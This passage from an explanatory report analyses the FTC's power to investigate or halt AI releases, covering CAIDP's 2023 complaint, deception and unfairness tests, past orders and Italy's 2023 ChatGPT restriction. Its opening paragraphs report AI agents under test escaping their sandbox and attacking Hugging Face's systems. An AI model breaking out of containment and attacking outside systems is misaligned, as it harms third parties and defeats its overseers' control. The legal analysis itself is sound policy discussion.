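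The background was a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026).

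FTC officials said the attack did not cause the investigation. In Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the issue more urgent. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, also reported that the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure.

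The official dates are not quite consistent. A senior official told the *Post* that Ferguson had opened the investigation "a few weeks ago", but OpenAI had disclosed the attack ten weeks earlier. The FTC told CBS that the investigation began in the summer, which fits the other dates better if it means June or early July. None of the officials explained Ferguson's original concerns, so it is unclear why he opened the investigation.

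Ferguson did not share all the fears of the companies he was investigating. Walker reported that Ferguson had recently accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. The day before the investigation became public, AI companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House. Trump called fears about AI a hoax but said the government could use existing laws against companies that caused harm. An investigation under the FTC Act was consistent with that position because it required no new legislation.

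The formal demands followed on October 14, the same day that eight states sued OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had sent CIDs of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and records of the companies' privacy policies. OpenAI's response was much milder than Altman's in 2023. A spokesperson said that safety remained a top priority and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

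The 2023 demand also covered advertising, privacy and data security. It asked mainly about what OpenAI's products said and how the company handled personal data. By 2026 the FTC was also concerned about unreleased models that had attacked outsiders during tests. The link to consumer protection is less obvious here than it was for ChatGPT, because the victims had not bought anything from OpenAI and the models were not yet on sale. The FTC may have requested marketing materials to establish that link, by comparing the companies' promises about safety with what happened in their tests.

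On October 26, the FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, people at other AI companies had received the same kind of demand. The spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI was one of those companies. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, had warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

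The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR among the organizations under investigation, but the FTC may want it only as a witness, for its knowledge of the companies' models.

By then, Ferguson's public position had come close to part of CAIDP's argument. Curi reported that he said companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The FTC has still not announced any order stopping a release. On September 28, two days before the investigation became public, OpenAI itself said it would halt the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests. The Associated Press described this as a delay.

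No public information connects the new investigation to the old one. Reuters, the Associated Press and Walker all described the events leading up to the new investigation without mentioning CAIDP or the 2023 demand. FTC staff may well have reviewed the answers OpenAI gave three years earlier, but the agency has not said whether they did.

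## Could the FTC lawfully have stopped GPT releases?

The FTC probably could not have lawfully stopped GPT releases in 2023, at least on the evidence in CAIDP's complaint. It had clear authority to investigate OpenAI and could have brought a case under Section 5. But to stop a release, it would have had to win that case or convince a federal judge that it was likely to win, and then justify a halt rather than a milder remedy.

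### From an investigation to a halt

The FTC does not have to believe that a company broke the law to investigate it. It can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), like the one it sent OpenAI in July 2023, if it has reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice.

To bring a case, the commissioners must vote that they have reason to believe the company has violated Section 5 and that a case would serve the public interest. The agency's lawyers must then prove the violation. CAIDP asked the FTC to "find" that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, but the commissioners could not have made that finding from a complaint alone.

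The FTC could seek to halt GPT releases in two ways. CAIDP mentioned both in paragraph 140 of its complaint but did not discuss what either would require. One is an administrative case, which FTC lawyers argue before an administrative law judge. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who may issue a cease-and-desist order. The company can challenge that order in a federal appeals court. Once the order is final, the company faces civil penalties if it violates it.

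This can take years. The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory with poor data security, in August 2013 and issued its order in July 2016. On that timetable, a case against OpenAI that began in April 2023 would have produced an order in early 2026, months after GPT-5 came out.

The FTC can also seek a federal court injunction, which is faster. Under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can sue if it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. For a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the administrative case proceeds, the judge weighs the interests for and against a halt and considers how likely the FTC is to win that case. If the FTC has not yet begun the administrative case, it has at most 20 days to do so. A court can also issue a permanent injunction "in proper cases", but only after the FTC proves the violation.

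Section 13(b) did not suit Rotenberg's version of the request, which was to prevent further releases until safeguards existed. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it was not training GPT-5, so the FTC would have had to argue that the company was about to break the law with a model that did not exist. An injunction against GPT-4 would have avoided that problem, but the judge would have had to consider the effect on the people and businesses already using it. If the FTC had won a case over GPT-4, it could have issued an order that also covered later models, since its orders can cover somewhat more than the conduct it has proved.

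CAIDP's request for a rulemaking would not have stopped GPT releases quickly either. To write a consumer protection rule under its general authority, the FTC must publish an advance notice, notify Congress, propose a text and offer an informal hearing, where participants may be able to cross-examine witnesses. It must also have reason to believe the practice is prevalent, which was hard to show for a product category only a few months old. Even the FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, a widely condemned practice, took from December 2021 to early 2024.

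### Testing a deception claim

CAIDP's allegation that GPT-4 states falsehoods persuasively is legally strongest as a claim that OpenAI failed to warn its customers properly. The FTC would have had to prove three things.

The first is a misleading representation, omission or practice. Silence alone is usually not enough. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC held that a tractor maker's failure to warn farmers about a fuel hazard was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had not said anything that its silence made misleading. OpenAI, however, had advertised GPT-4's high exam scores. The FTC could have argued that this was misleading unless customers also learned that the model's mistakes had become more convincing.

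The FTC would next have had to show that the omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It would not have had to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived. But OpenAI had published warnings about errors, and a reasonable user who had read them could hardly have expected perfect accuracy. The FTC would have answered that a warning in a blog post or technical document does not correct the impression a product gives. Its policy statement on deception, which CAIDP cited, treats fine print the same way. Without evidence of what users saw and understood, it is hard to say who would have won this point.

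Materiality would have been easy to show, because accuracy obviously affects whether someone pays for a chatbot that answers questions.

Even a successful deception case would probably not have led to a halt. In *Jacob Siegel* (1946), the Supreme Court reviewed an FTC order that banned a coat maker from using the brand name "Alpacuna". The Court sent the case back so the FTC could consider whether adding an explanation to the name would be enough. OpenAI would have argued that a clearer warning in the chat window was enough.

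CAIDP replied that warnings are not enough. In paragraph 147 it quoted the FTC's March 2023 guidance that merely warning customers about misuse is "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". But that guidance concerns customers who use AI tools to defraud other people, so it does not help much with a customer whom the chatbot has misinformed, though it is useful in an unfairness case.

### Testing an unfairness claim

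Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal money or passwords, is a good test case for unfairness. CAIDP quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was useful for drafting phishing emails.

The FTC would first have had to show that selling GPT-4 caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Phishing causes such injury, and the fact that criminals send the emails would not have helped OpenAI much. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against the company behind Qchex, a website for creating and sending checks, because the company had not properly verified that its users controlled the accounts they drew on. But in that case the FTC had evidence of years of fraudulent checks. CAIDP had no figures on how much phishing GPT-4 had caused, or how much would have happened without it.

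The FTC would have had a much easier time showing that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury. The victims of a phishing email may never have used ChatGPT, and a warning to the criminal who used it to write the email does not protect them.

The last part of the test is whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury, and the result depends on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is selling GPT-4 at all, every legitimate use, such as writing, programming or tutoring, counts as a benefit. The FTC would probably have lost that comparison in 2023. It would have done better to challenge the sale of GPT-4 without a particular safeguard, such as better monitoring of accounts that produce large numbers of suspicious emails. The FTC would then have had to weigh the injury only against what OpenAI and its customers gained from doing without the safeguard. But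 if it had won that case, the obvious remedy would have been an order to add the safeguard.

### Guidance and international principles

Besides these tests, CAIDP relied on the FTC's AI guidance and on emerging norms for governing AI. The FTC cannot enforce either as law. A company that ignores the guidance is more likely to be investigated and will find it harder to claim surprise, but the FTC must still prove that the company violated the statute.

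The norms came from two documents. One was the OECD's AI principles, which the members of that organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries adopted in 2019 with US support. Under those principles, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The other was the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition called The Public Voice published in 2018. Under the guidelines, a system should be deployed only after an adequate evaluation. CAIDP called both documents "established public policies" within the meaning of the FTC Act.

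That is a stretch, particularly for the Universal Guidelines, which more than 300 experts and 70 organizations had endorsed but no legislature had enacted. The guidelines came from The Public Voice, which EPIC had set up, so CAIDP was partly relying on a policy from Rotenberg's former organization.

Even if both documents qualified, they would not have been enough to establish unfairness. CAIDP wrote in paragraph 138 that the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies in deciding whether a practice is unfair. But under the statute, which CAIDP quotes in footnote 143, the FTC only "may" consider them, and they "may not serve as a primary basis" for the decision. At most, the principles could have supported a case that the FTC had already made with evidence of injury.

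The appeals court in the LabMD case was stricter still, writing that the FTC must find its standards of unfairness in well-established policies expressed in the Constitution, statutes or the common law. That court covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge a cease-and-desist order in any circuit where it does business, so OpenAI could have appealed there.

### Khan, Cruz and the House hearing

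Khan thought the FTC already had the authority it needed. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in April 2023. In her *New York Times* article the following month, she warned that AI tools trained on flawed data could automate discrimination in jobs and housing. She also wanted the FTC to pursue both scammers and the "upstream firms" whose tools enabled the scams.

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected in a letter to Khan dated September 11, 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023). He accepted that the FTC could bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that Congress had never authorized it to police AI and that the CID to OpenAI showed the agency doing so anyway.

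Congress had passed no law on the subject, but it wrote Section 5 in general terms so that the FTC would not need a new statute for each new product. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the FTC use its unfairness power against the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security, although no statute specifically gave the agency authority over data security. Cruz's objection is stronger against the rest of what CAIDP wanted. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to approve new drugs before sale, but it has given the FTC no such power over AI. If the FTC had required every developer to pass an assessment before release, a court might well have questioned whether Congress had authorized it.

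Cruz also argued that by examining training data for bias or misinformation, the FTC would be regulating constitutionally protected speech. That objection does not apply to false claims a company makes to sell its product, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It also has little to do with a data leak. But an order specifying which false statements GPT-4 must not produce would raise a constitutional question. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

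His third objection was that the FTC had traditionally dealt with harm from a product's use rather than its design. He compared Khan's approach to regulating how cell phones are designed to enforce the do-not-call registry. The FTC's history supports this objection less than he suggested, because the agency had also challenged a product's design. In December 2022, it accused the maker of the video game *Fortnite* of harming children by turning on voice and text chat by default, and the company agreed to change the settings. In that case, though, the FTC alleged that children had already been bullied and harassed.

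Cruz also asked Khan what evidence the FTC had, before it sent the CID, that gave it reason to believe OpenAI had violated Section 5. The FTC needs reason to believe the law was violated to file a case, but not to issue a CID, as Cruz had more or less acknowledged earlier in the letter. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to make it easier for staff to issue CIDs about AI products for the next ten years. The commissioners evidently did not share his doubts about the FTC's power to investigate, but the vote did not address his point about speech.

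A similar dispute came up at the House Judiciary Committee's hearing on July 13, 2023, the day the CID leaked. Dan Bishop, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Khan what authority the FTC had over false statements about people, since defamation is normally a matter for state law. Khan replied that defamation was not a focus of the agency's enforcement, but that misusing people's private information to train AI could be a form of fraud or deception. She said the FTC looked for substantial injury, which could take many forms.

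The FTC cannot enforce state defamation law, but conduct that breaks state law can also violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT was generating false claims that real people had committed crimes and did little to prevent it, the FTC could have alleged that this was an unfair practice. It would still have had to prove each part of the unfairness test.

### What the FTC has ordered before

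The FTC has made companies destroy algorithms, which is more drastic than delaying a release. In May 2021 it finalized a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In March 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that they had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. CAIDP lists both settlements on its case page.

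These settlements suggest a better legal basis for removing GPT-4 from the market than the one CAIDP chose. If the FTC had proved that OpenAI trained the model on unlawfully obtained personal data, it could have asked for the model's deletion. But Everalbum had broken its own promises and WW had allegedly violated a specific law on children's privacy, while the United States has no general law against collecting what adults post publicly. Both companies also settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed the terms.

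Settlements also offer precedents for CAIDP's milder requests. Facebook's 2019 agreement with the FTC requires it to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and to have an outside assessor check its privacy program. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. That ban is the closest the FTC has come to the kind of halt CAIDP wanted, although it applied to a company using AI, not one developing a model.

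LabMD refused to settle, and its case shows a limit on what the FTC can order. In June 2018 the appeals court threw out the agency's order requiring LabMD to maintain a "reasonable" data security program. The judges objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything specific, so no court could tell whether LabMD had complied. An order not to release a new GPT model would have been specific enough. But CAIDP wanted OpenAI to resume releases only once it complied with the FTC's AI guidance, and that guidance's standard of "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound" is no more precise than "reasonable". The FTC would have had to replace those words with particular tests and passing scores, which CAIDP did not propose.

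The FTC's case over Rytr's AI writing tool was closer to a potential case over GPT-4 because it concerned what customers might do with generated text. The FTC filed it in September 2024, when Khan was still chair, over a feature that wrote customer reviews. Broadband Breakfast reported that the agency thought the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the case.

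On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. Chair Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only sitting commissioners, made the decision, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency decided the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a Section 5 violation, and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency as rejecting condemnation of a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner."

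The reversal is a policy change by two commissioners, not a court ruling, so it does not show what the FTC could have done in 2023. But it would count heavily against a similar complaint now. The law firm Hogan Lovells concluded in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power. GPT-4 would also have been a harder target than Rytr's review feature under either policy, because nobody could say that fraud was GPT-4's only likely use.

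### Italy's restriction on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did in a day what CAIDP wanted the FTC to do. On March 30, 2023, the date of CAIDP's complaint, the Garante's president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante announced the order the next day. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

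The Garante could move quickly because Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator limit or ban data processing directly. The GDPR also requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes personal data and to be able to show that it complies. The FTC has no equivalent power to suspend a company's use of data, and it must prove deception or injury itself.

OpenAI's executives met the regulators by video on April 5. Six days later the authority set its terms for lifting the restriction, in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to:

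- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models, and show it to users before they signed up;
- let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
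- ask Italian users their age and turn away minors.

OpenAI also had to submit a plan for proper age verification by May 31 and run a public information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

These terms were much more specific than CAIDP's, which helps explain why the halt lasted only four weeks. They were also narrower, since the Garante did not require an independent assessment of GPT-4 or ask OpenAI to show that the model was safe. Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the restriction with the privacy notice, the option to refuse the use of personal data for training, and the age checks, all of which OpenAI adopted within weeks.

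In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training without an adequate legal basis and failing to report the March 2023 data leak, and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, and the judge held that the pending case should have moved to Ireland then.

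The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, in which case no regulator could punish that conduct. The day after the ruling, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

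The judgment does not undermine the 2023 restriction, which the Garante imposed almost a year before Ireland became the lead regulator. The judge also noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take urgent temporary measures even when another country's regulator is in charge.
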